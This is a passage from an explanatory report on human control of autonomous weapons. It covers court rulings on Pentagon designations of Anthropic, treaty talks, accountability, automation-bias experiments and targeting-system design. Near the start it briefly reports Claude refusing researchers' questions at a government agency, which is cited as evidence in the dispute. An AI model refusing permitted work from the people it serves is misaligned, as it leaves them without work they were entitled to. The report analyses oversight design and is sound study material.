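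On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority held that the second statute requires no hostile intent, and that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The majority also considered the Pentagon's fears reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence, which included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a potential operation would violate its terms of use.

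Anthropic had resolved the reported refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The dissenting judge thought the second statute also required malicious intent.

Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's decision by mid-November. The second designation remains in force, and the Pentagon can order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon contracts. The California court's injunction still blocks the first designation. These rulings concern purchasing powers and free speech, and neither decides how much human control a weapon needs.

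### The Geneva talks

The only worldwide negotiations devoted to autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control that would apply from a weapon's design to its use. The Lieber Institute reports that the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

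After the experts' report in September, the treaty's members agreed in November to spend two more years developing an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. It could become a protocol that binds the states that join it, or a non-binding political declaration. The November decision means that the UN missed its goal of a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026.

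The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a binding text. Supporters could avoid this by negotiating elsewhere, as happened with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but major military powers might stay out. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban.

### Would a treaty add anything?

The United States argues that the law of war already requires human judgment when attackers identify targets, weigh civilian harm and take precautions. It also argues that a fixed standard could put forces that obey it at a disadvantage against enemies who don't, and that autonomous functions may reduce civilian casualties by making attacks more accurate.

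Supporters of a treaty can accept much of this and still find the existing law too vague. Two governments could apply the same rule of proportionality to the drones on the supply road and disagree about whether the commander knew enough to attack. A treaty would make the ban clear if the law already forbids such an attack. If the law allows it, those who think a person should know the particular target need a new rule.

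A treaty would also be harder to change than a national policy. The Pentagon can waive its senior review, and the president ordered a new directive within 90 days. Governments may also be more willing to accept limits if their rivals accept the same ones.

A treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same drone may be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on its software and orders, and they can learn little about the orders from wreckage like that from Zaporizhzhia. A treaty could require states to keep records of each attack, but an army that broke the rules would have a reason to withhold or falsify its records.

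The argument about enemies who ignore the rules is weaker than it looks, because it applies equally to the existing law of war, which the United States accepts. But it does show that a treaty would do little to protect civilians from these weapons if the main producers did not join.

On balance, the argument for a clearer rule is stronger than the argument that existing law suffices, because the disagreement over the supply-road example is about what the law requires, and better compliance wouldn't settle it. Whether a binding treaty is the best way to get that rule depends on who would join, and the November decision gives little reason to expect the United States or Russia to join soon.

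### Who answers for a wrongful strike?

A state is responsible under international law for violations by its armed forces, whatever weapon they used. It may owe reparations even if no individual committed a crime. But injured families usually have no practical way to enforce this responsibility against a foreign military.

Criminal responsibility depends on what a person knew and intended. An operator who deliberately sends an autonomous weapon against civilians commits a war crime, just as he would with a rifle. Responsibility is harder to assign when a weapon that passed its tests is used under a lawful order and then attacks a school bus. The programmer never chose the bus, the officials who approved the weapon saw good test results, and the commander expected it to find a truck. A mistake alone is not a war crime, and each of these people may have acted reasonably.

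Commanders can also be liable for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. This doctrine is hard to apply to machines because a weapon can't commit a crime. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm that hunts for tanks after their formation has scattered. If one of the swarm's strikes violates the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack on the original formation would be responsible.

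Under the US approach, people remain accountable throughout a weapon's life, from its designers and the officials who approve it to its commanders and operators. Having so many responsible people makes it easier for each to blame someone else. The presidential memorandum does little to resolve this, because its accountability section makes commanders answerable for obligations on free speech, surveillance and civil liberties but doesn't address wrongful strikes.

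Human approval doesn't guarantee accountability. People approved the strikes in Uruzgan and Kabul, and military investigators found no violation of the law of war in either case, although four officers received reprimands after Uruzgan. Autonomous weapons would widen the existing gap in accountability.

Investigators can ask a person who made a decision what he saw and why he acted. If software made the choice, they need stored images, the software version, the settings and the orders. The Senate draft's requirement to keep records of target selection would preserve some of this evidence but would not oblige the Pentagon to publish it. In October the department was still withholding its report on the school in Minab.

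## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Keeping a person in the loop prevents wrongful strikes only if that person notices when the software is wrong. In experiments, people catch some of a machine's errors, accept many others, and reject good advice. How often they do each depends on how sure they are of their own judgement, how much work they have, and how well the machine has performed before.

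### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a bakery that software has labelled a command post. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. An officer who sees no warning about a clinic beside the target may assume that no clinic is there.

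People also reject a machine's correct advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, and that the crew, under extreme stress, replaced this with their own wrong judgement. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system's recorded data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

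Software with a record of success is harder to supervise. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. One possible reason is that checking good software rarely seems worthwhile. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 10% of the right ones will reject 135 targets, 40 of them correctly. If developers improve the software until only 10 nominations are wrong, the same reviewer will reject 107 targets, eight of them correctly. The reviewer still prevents eight wrongful strikes, but colleagues will see that more than nine in ten of the reviewer's objections are mistaken.

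False alarms have the opposite effect. If software marks too many harmless objects, checking them adds work, and users start to ignore the marks, including the correct ones. Obvious mistakes reduce trust the most. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, describe an earlier experiment in which users relied less on an aid that made errors on easy targets, even when it performed perfectly on the hard ones, where they needed it most.

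### An experiment with simulated drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to act as drone operators and reminded them in the instructions that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight greyscale pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

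The robot introduced itself as fallible. Participants did not know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

| Result | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers that people reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants would have done better to ignore the robot. In the laboratory, their first answers were right about 72% of the time, and the robot disagreed at random, so it was wrong about 72% of the times it disagreed. Participants still used some judgement of their own, since they were more likely to switch when their first answer had been wrong. They were also less willing to reverse a first judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy".

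People were more likely to defer when they were unsure. In the laboratory, those who reversed their answer had rated their initial confidence at about 49 out of 100, versus 66 for those who kept it. Online participants rated the robot's skill at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, although they had no evidence of how well it performed. A humanlike appearance made little difference. People reversed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid and in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that showed its verdict in a text box.

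The experiment was designed to make people unsure. Participants could not look at the symbols again once they had vanished, and never learned whether their answers were right. Holbrook and colleagues say the task bears "no resemblance" to real military procedures for detecting threats. The experiment's results apply best to a reviewer who has little evidence apart from the machine's output.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

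*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a larger experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, which gave them a way to check identifications. After five practice rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with parts of the aircraft hidden.

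In most rounds, participants then received advice labeled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser was described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answer 23% of the time.

After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to expect good results from AI but not enough to recognise its limits. The survey compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show that teaching someone about AI would change their chance of switching in the same way.

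Skill at the task also mattered. Participants who got every practice round right switched their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. These figures include switches from wrong answers to right ones, so they are not error rates.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%.

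Those percentages are shares of all the trials analysed, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the chance of following it, as estimated by the statistical model, was about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while civilians responded about equally to both descriptions.

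The cadets' military education may explain the difference, but other factors may too. The cadets scored 77% in the practice rounds, while the civilians scored 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. The model adjusts for practice scores, but it can't adjust for every other difference between volunteers at an officer academy in 2025 and civilians in nine countries in 2022.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is probably too high. The paper describes the analysis as covering only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, the analysis includes 516 trials, close to the roughly 524 expected for AI advice of any kind (236 cadets in five easier rounds, with AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions). Contradictory advice alone should have produced about half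 that number. Many of the supposed rejections were therefore probably cases in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had no reason to switch.

### Time pressure

A civilian task provides better evidence that people discard good advice. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 Americans 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

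The system's help raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. The system alone would have made six mistakes in 78 pairs, while the average participant with its help made between 16 and 17. Participants overruled many of its correct answers and missed most of its errors.

An army may still have reason to keep the reviewer, because average accuracy treats every mistake as equal. Rejecting a real military target loses an opportunity that may come again, while approving a family home as a target kills people. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy could prevent the worst errors, but the experiment gives little reason to expect this, because participants' accuracy fell whenever the system was wrong. In trials where the system erred, participants switched to its wrong answer 33% of the time when they had first called their own answer a guess, and 6.7% of the time when they had been "definitely"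 sure.

Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of trials with a two-second view and in 14.8% with a ten-second view. Most of that extra reliance helped them, because the system was usually right. On pairs the system got wrong, its advice reduced accuracy by 44% with the two-second view and 31% with the ten-second view. The difference between these two reductions was not statistically significant, but the experiment included only two system errors at each viewing time and could easily have missed a real effect.

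### Workload and fatigue

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* tested how well people take over from automation by having them resolve conflicts it had missed. Compared with themselves at other times, participants were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict for each one-unit rise in workload, and 1.4 times less likely for each one-unit rise in fatigue. People whose average workload was higher than others' did no worse, so a sudden surge of targets may be more dangerous than a job that is always busy.

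The clearest recent evidence from serving personnel concerns fatigue. Smith and colleagues, most of them at the US Naval Health Research Center, analysed results from 36 service members trained to find threats on the sea floor. Participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and searched realistic sonar images in four sessions of up to three hours. In three of the sessions, software drew a dashed circle around possible targets. The software missed some real targets and circled some harmless objects. Its error rates are secret but match those of the equipment in use.

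With the software's help, the participants detected targets about as accurately after a day awake as when they were rested. But their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right, and their trust in the software declined. Nobody searched without the software while tired, so the experiment can't show how much it helped them stay accurate.

The loss of reliable confidence matters because, in the real task, operators rate their confidence in each detection, and those ratings help decide what the navy sends to confirm or destroy the object. A tired analyst in a targeting cell might likewise identify as many targets as before but be worse at judging which ones need a second look.

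### How far a laboratory resembles a targeting cell

Unlike these volunteers, targeting staff can reopen the video, order a new satellite image, and ask a colleague or a lawyer. Many have training and years of experience. They may have hours to assess a prepared target, while most of the volunteers saw their evidence for seconds.

Other differences suggest that the experiments make review look easier than it is. The shape of an aircraft's tail is visible in a picture, but whether a man belongs to an armed group usually isn't. The volunteers faced no penalty for saying no, whereas an Israeli officer who worked with Lavender said that superiors shouted for more targets. About half of the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong. If real software is wrong much less often, reviewers see few mistakes and have more reason to stop looking for them.

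Most experiments also last less than an hour, too short for anyone to get used to a system. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months in a realistic command exercise. The cadets then had to divide losses between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Their adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which sacrificed all the civilians.

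About 48% of the cadets changed their answer after receiving advice, and the robot adviser was as influential as the human one. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. The question had no correct answer, so there was no mistake to catch, and no group answered again without advice, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. Still, nothing in the study suggests that months of working with a machine make people immune to its recommendations.

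The percentages from these experiments can't predict how often a targeting officer would approve a wrong target. Shereshevsky's experiment, mentioned in connection with Gaza, found no automation bias. But in the drone-strike and face-matching experiments, where participants couldn't look at the evidence again, they deferred to the machine most often when they were unsure. A reviewer who sees only the software's summary of a target is similarly unable to check the evidence.

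### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can fire automatically while its crew supervises. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

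The British Ministry of Defence published a summary in 2004 of its inquiry into how a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile diving towards the battery. The crew sent an electronic signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. The inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognising such a missile were too broad. It also found that the US Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

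The Patriot system also misidentified the Navy jet as an incoming missile. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot operations were largely automatic and that operators learned to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. Even if the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report four false missiles for every ten real ones.

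Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because units used the automated settings by default. The army had taught the Patriot crews to trust the system. The West Point results suggest that education can make people more careful with software, but the crews' training made them less careful.

### How much time each target could get

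American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed them, so the calculation here assumes 10 reviewers were on duty at all times.

minutes per reviewer for each target = reviewers on duty × 1,440 ÷ (targets × reviewers per target)

With one reviewer per target, this gives 10 × 1,440 ÷ 1,000 = 14.4 minutes. The table shows how the result changes with the number of targets and with a second reviewer. The middle row uses the campaign's average over 38 days.

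| Targets in a day | One reviewer per target | Two reviewers per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes each |
| 340 | 42 minutes | 21 minutes each |
| 100 | 144 minutes | 72 minutes each |

A second reviewer is useful only if the two work independently. Suppose one person with 14.4 minutes catches 80% of wrong targets, and a person with half that time catches 60%. Two independent reviewers, each with half the time, would together catch 84%. If the second tends to go along with the first one's approval, the pair may do worse than one person with the full time.

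Several things could reduce the time for each target below 14.4 minutes. Keeping 10 people on duty around the clock takes 30 people working eight-hour shifts. A cell of 20 people working those shifts would have 9.6 minutes for each target, even if they did nothing else. Reviewers also examine targets they reject. If they turned down a quarter of all nominations, they would examine 1,333 to approve 1,000, and the 14.4 minutes would fall to 10.8. Targets also don't arrive evenly. If 500 came in during four hours, 10 reviewers would have 4.8 minutes for each.

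Reviewers could spend longer on each new target if other targets had been prepared in advance. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 targets had already passed a full review and needed only five minutes each to confirm. That would take 4,000 of the 14,400 minutes available and leave 52 minutes for each of the 200 new targets.

How reviewers use those minutes matters as much as how many they have. A reviewer who spent five minutes rereading the file on the school in Minab would have learned nothing new, but one who spent that time checking a recent satellite image might have saved the school.

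### Has approval become a formality?

Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*, a newsletter article on the Iran war, reports that experts think human oversight is becoming a "rubber stamp". It cites the number of targets on the first day and a claim from exercises that about 20 people can now do work that once took 2,000, but neither figure measures how carefully anyone checked a target.

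Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that when software combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation, the reviewer has fewer points at which to notice a mistake. Staff who repeatedly defer to the software may also lose the ability to do the analysis themselves, so their review could get worse even if the rules stay the same. The memo presents this as a risk and gives no measurements from military units.

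The strongest evidence for the rubber-stamp claim is the testimony from Gaza about 20-second checks. Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* report from December 2024, think that early accounts of officers having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept. Even if they are right, this doesn't show that the review was careful. Commanders who tell staff to accept the software's results after a brief look have made the approval a formality by policy, even if the staff have no bias. Kahn and colleagues similarly note that orders to trust software more than its accuracy warrants could cause harm without any automation bias among operators.

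Supporters of the software reply that it takes over the search for information and leaves analysts more time for judgement. This is plausible, but the benefit depends on how many targets commanders then expect. Suppose each target once took 60 minutes of gathering information and 10 of judgement, and software cuts the gathering to 10. In the same total time, staff can now either spend an hour judging each target or approve three and a half times as many targets with 10 minutes of judgement each.

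People also make mistakes without such software, and a fair comparison needs to include them. Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, describes one in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). In Afghanistan in August 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome, although he opposes letting machines decide whom to kill. The strike cell in Kabul made a worse mistake after following a car for eight hours.

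There is good evidence that some Israeli units rubber-stamped the machine's recommendations in the first weeks of the Gaza war, though the military disputes this. For Iran, the calculation above shows that a real review of each target was possible with enough staff and preparation, but it doesn't show that such reviews took place.

The number of targets that reviewers reject, the most obvious record to ask for, isn't enough to show how many of the machine's mistakes they catch. Suppose two cells each reject 2% of nominations. In one, 2% of nominations are wrong and the reviewers catch them all. In the other, 20% are wrong and the reviewers catch one in ten. To tell these cells apart, investigators would need independent analysts to re-examine a random sample of approved targets, or a test that adds files with known errors to the queue.

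System logs could show how long each reviewer had a file open, which images or reports they looked at, and whether they changed anything before approving it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require logs that auditors can examine. Staff rosters would replace the assumed 10 reviewers with a real number. Comparing these records with those from before the software arrived would show whether analysts used the time it saved to examine each target longer or to approve more of them. Neither the American nor the Israeli military has published such records for Iran or Gaza.

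## Which design choices keep the engagement decision with a person?

An approval button gives a person little control over a strike if they have only a few seconds to decide and only the software's summary to go on. How much time and information they get depends on choices engineers and commanders make before the attack. Engineers and commanders also decide what the weapon does if nobody responds to the approval request.

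### A two-part test

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions a system must meet to be under meaningful human control. The paper counts operators, screens and procedures as part of the system, along with the machine.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. If a commander would not attack with children present, the system must hold fire when children are there and correctly recognise when they are not. A weapon that can't recognise a child may still meet the condition if its operator would see the child and could stop the attack in time.

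This condition covers what would have happened in other circumstances, so a successful strike doesn't prove that anyone was in control. A weapon that destroys a radar with nobody nearby fails the condition if it would also have destroyed a similar-looking truck with a family beside it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that correctly sorted photographs of wolves and huskies by looking for snow. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so the software would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

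The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs, deploys or operates the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may hold them responsible. Suppose the programmers know that a weapon confuses two kinds of vehicle but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody then meets the condition, although everyone has acted in good faith.

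The test doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree with critics who think such approval is always necessary, and with those who think existing targeting procedures are enough. They accept that the test's result depends on whose reasons should count and how reliably the system must respond to them. Passing the test doesn't make an attack lawful, because a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is still in full control of it.

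*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a more practical list of requirements, taken from earlier research. Supervisors must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to act, and want to do the job properly, so a stop button, which only lets them intervene, is not enough.

### A loitering munition and a radar

In this invented case, an army wants to destroy a truck-mounted air-defence radar in an orchard 600 metres from a village. The commander sends one loitering munition, which may search until 10:30 within an area of four square kilometres around the orchard that excludes the village.

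The munition launches at 10:00 and flies 30 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour, arriving at 10:18. At 10:07 the radar's crew switches it off and drives away. At 10:21 the munition's software marks a truck in the orchard, but it is a well-drilling truck whose raised mast looks like the radar's. The operator needs 32 seconds of video to notice that the people around it are drilling a well, and the munition's dive takes 15 seconds.

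The table compares two versions of the same munition. One waits for the operator's consent, and the other attacks after 20 seconds unless the operator vetoes the attack.

| Time | Waits for consent | Proceeds unless stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 10:21:00 | Software marks the truck and requests approval | Software marks the truck and starts a 20-second countdown |
| 10:21:12 | Jamming cuts the link while the operator is still looking | Jamming cuts the link while the operator is still looking |
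| 10:21:20 | No approval has arrived, so the munition keeps circling | No veto has arrived, so the munition dives |
| 10:21:35 | Still circling | It hits the drilling truck |
| 10:21:50 | The link returns | The operator has no picture |
| 10:22:10 | The operator recognises the drilling crew and rejects the target | |
| 10:30:00 | The munition flies to an empty field chosen before launch and disarms itself | |

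The software makes the same mistake in both versions, and the operator is equally careful. In one version, the drilling crew survives because the munition does not strike if the operator does not respond.

In the other version, the operator would have recognised the mistake at 10:21:32, three seconds before impact. That is probably too late to call off the weapon, so a working link would not have saved the crew. A 60-second countdown would have been long enough.

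If the truck had been the radar, waiting for consent would have delayed the attack by 50 seconds. A truck travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers about 400 metres in that time. If the jamming had lasted until 10:30, the radar would have survived and could have kept guiding missiles at the army's aircraft.

### Consent or veto

According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a mistaken identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack, even if an operator can override the weapon, whereas a mistake by decision support software causes harm only if a person acts on it. A system that requires consent always needs a person's approval before it attacks, but a veto lets a person stop a mistaken attack only if they finish checking before the countdown ends.

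Letting an attack proceed unless the operator vetoes it is faster than requiring consent only when the review takes longer than the countdown. Under a consent rule, an operator who recognises an obvious target after eight seconds can approve the attack at once. The time saved by a veto rule therefore comes entirely from attacks that begin before anyone has finished reviewing them.

Suppose software proposes 1,000 attacks, 100 of them on wrong targets. Reviewers finish 800 of them in time, reject 80% of the wrong targets they examine and never reject a right one. If the weapon needs their consent, it attacks 720 right targets and 16 wrong ones. If it proceeds unless they stop it, it also carries out the 200 unreviewed attacks, on 180 right targets and 20 wrong ones.

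Whether that exchange is acceptable depends on the targets. If they are missiles about to hit a ship, missing 180 of them could kill hundreds of sailors, and the missiles carry no people. A veto is reasonable there, although the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that an air-defence system can mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. The radar near the village threatens aircraft, but the army can usually keep them away for a few more minutes, so consent is the better design for that attack.

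Under American policy, the version with a countdown is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and would need the Pentagon's senior review before use in an attack like this one. The version that waits for consent is semi-autonomous, as long as it has no mode intended to let it choose targets by itself.

Consent is still a weak safeguard if automation bias leads the operator to approve almost everything. A designer could require the operator to describe the object before seeing the software's label, but this may not be enough. In the simulated drone strikes described earlier, volunteers gave their own answers first and still reversed most of the answers the robot disputed. They could not look at the evidence again, so keeping the video available may be more useful than asking for a first opinion.

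### When the link fails

Makers or users must decide before launch what the weapon will do without contact.

| Lost-link setting | Danger to civilians | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a target of the permitted type and attack it | Nobody approves the particular target | Little, since jamming does not stop the attack |
| Continue against a target the operator has approved | People may arrive after the last picture | The attack fails if jamming starts before approval |
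| Circle until the link returns | Low while the battery lasts | The enemy has more time to hide or to shoot the weapon down |
| Leave and land or disarm at a chosen place | Low if nobody is at that place | The army loses the attack and perhaps the weapon |

The best setting can change during a flight. In the orchard, the munition should circle if it loses contact before approval, and leave if the link hasn't returned after a few minutes. If it loses contact after approval, continuing is easier to defend when the target is in an empty field. When the target is beside a village, the munition should break off if it still can.

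If munitions need an operator's approval to attack and jamming prevents it in 40 of every 100 flights, only 60 attack, so the army must launch 67% more to make the same number of attacks. Small drones, unlike larger uncrewed combat aircraft, rarely have enough battery to wait for contact or return.

If the Ukrainian account of the drone is right, the petrol station strike in Zaporizhzhia is the clearest available evidence of the danger of letting a drone attack without contact with its operator. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that can't finish its attack within the intended limits must stop or get further input from an operator. A weapon without a link can't get that input, so it must stop.

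### Limits on area, duration and target type

Limits on where a weapon can operate give a commander some control in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that changing a machine's surroundings can keep it under control just as well as improving the machine can. For example, a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could have its own lane. An army can't rearrange a battlefield this way, but it can confine a weapon to places where the weapon is unlikely to encounter anything it would mistake for its target.

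A smaller search area means fewer chances for such a mistake. Suppose there are five ordinary trucks per square kilometre and the software wrongly marks 2% of them. On average, it will wrongly mark 0.4 trucks in the four square kilometres around the orchard, compared with two in an area of 20 square kilometres. However, the munition can't follow a radar that leaves the search area.

A time limit reduces the risk of acting on outdated information. A truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour can be 2.5 kilometres away after five minutes and five kilometres away after ten, so doubling the delay quadruples the area it could be in. A short limit may expire before the munition has searched the whole area, particularly if it spends 18 of its 30 minutes travelling there.

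The order could also narrow the type of target to trucks that are transmitting radar signals. That would have protected the drilling crew. The enemy could then save the radar by switching it off, but it can't guide missiles while it's off, so the army would still get part of what it wanted.

There is little public evidence on how much these limits reduce wrongful strikes. Their effect also depends on who may change them. An intelligence officer said that his unit lowered the score needed to attack a person in Gaza when superiors demanded more targets. A design that lets the operator narrow the limits without approval, but requires the commander's approval to widen them, would make such a change harder during an attack.

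### Separate authority to nominate and to approve

In the orchard case, the analyst who located the radar nominates it and a commander who had no part in finding it approves the attack, so nobody approves their own nomination. One source told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 people to the Israeli tracking system on his own initiative. A rule requiring a second person's agreement would have prevented this.

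The rule requires another qualified person and extra time, which a small drone crew may not have when a target is about to drive away. It also does little to protect against bad data that everyone shares. In the Minab school case, the DIA's analysts and Central Command's staff were separate groups, yet the old description passed from one to the other.

The software can also undermine the separation between the two officers' decisions. If the same program nominates a target, estimates the civilian harm and recommends approval, both officers may simply be accepting its output. The commander needs some evidence that is independent of the nomination.

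### Display of source, age and uncertainty

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult. For a targeting screen, this means showing the source and time of each fact.

The operator in the orchard case should see that the last radar signal came at 10:07, 14 minutes before the software marked the truck, and that only the camera supports the match. Both facts affect how likely the mark is to be correct. Suppose the software recognises 90% of radars of this type and wrongly marks 2% of ordinary trucks, and there are 20 ordinary trucks in the search area. If the radar is certainly still there, about 69% of the software's marks will be correct. If there is only a 50% chance that it has stayed, about 53% will be. A screen that showed "90% accurate" in both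 situations would mislead the operator.

Extra information takes time to read, and warnings on every target soon become routine. CNN's sources said senior officers bypassed repeated warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. If their account is right, showing the age of the data wasn't enough. The software could instead block a target from going to approval once its evidence passes an age limit, unless a named senior officer overrides it. This would delay some attacks on targets that have not changed, such as runways, so the limit should vary by type of target.

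### An independent check before approval

A check is independent only if it could reveal a mistake in the original evidence. Rereading the file or running the same software on the same picture can't do this. In the orchard case, the army could use a separate receiver to listen for the radar. If the camera software wrongly marks 2% of trucks and the receiver wrongly reports a signal from 5%, both mistakes would occur together for only 0.1% of trucks, provided they have different causes.

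Finding and using a second source may take minutes. A small civilian study suggests that checking everything can also be a poor use of reviewers' time. Faas and colleagues asked four groups of three people with a background in psychology or computer science to supervise an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about approaches such as looking for errors where they knew the AI was weak and concentrating on borderline cases.

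These were the participants' impressions, and grading is much less serious than targeting. An army also can't leave targets unexamined just because the software gives them high confidence scores, since the underlying records may be wrong. It could require an independent check on every target that is close to civilians or based on old evidence, and on a random sample of the rest. A recent satellite image would have provided such a check for the school in Minab.

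### Records for later review

Records help investigators find the person who made each choice, as the tracing condition requires, and help developers prevent the same mistake in future, though they can't stop the attack they describe. The transcript from Uruzgan, for example, lets outsiders see when the crew changed "children" into "potential adolescents".

For the orchard strike, investigators would need the picture as the operator saw it, the software version, the search limits, the lost-link setting and the time of each input. A munition with a countdown should also record whether the operator opened the picture and whether a veto could have reached the munition. Without those records, investigators couldn't tell a deliberate decision not to intervene from a broken link.

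Storing this material costs little compared with the weapon, but sending it uses radio capacity that the operator may need, and anything stored only on board is likely to be destroyed. Secrecy is another obstacle. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog report on the GAO survey, the Air Force complained in a response of too little transparency about the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models. Investigators can see from a log that such a model marked a drilling truck, but they may not be able to explain why.

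### Testing and retesting

The example of the wolves and huskies suggests how to test the munition's software. Testers should show it radars on bare ground and in snow, and drilling trucks in orchards, to find out whether it recognises the radar or the place where radars usually stand. They should then test the whole system with real operators, limited time and interruptions to the link. A munition that classifies every vehicle correctly in a laboratory may still attack too soon if nobody has tested the countdown with a tired operator.

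Rare mistakes take many trials to rule out. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below:

3 ÷ *n*

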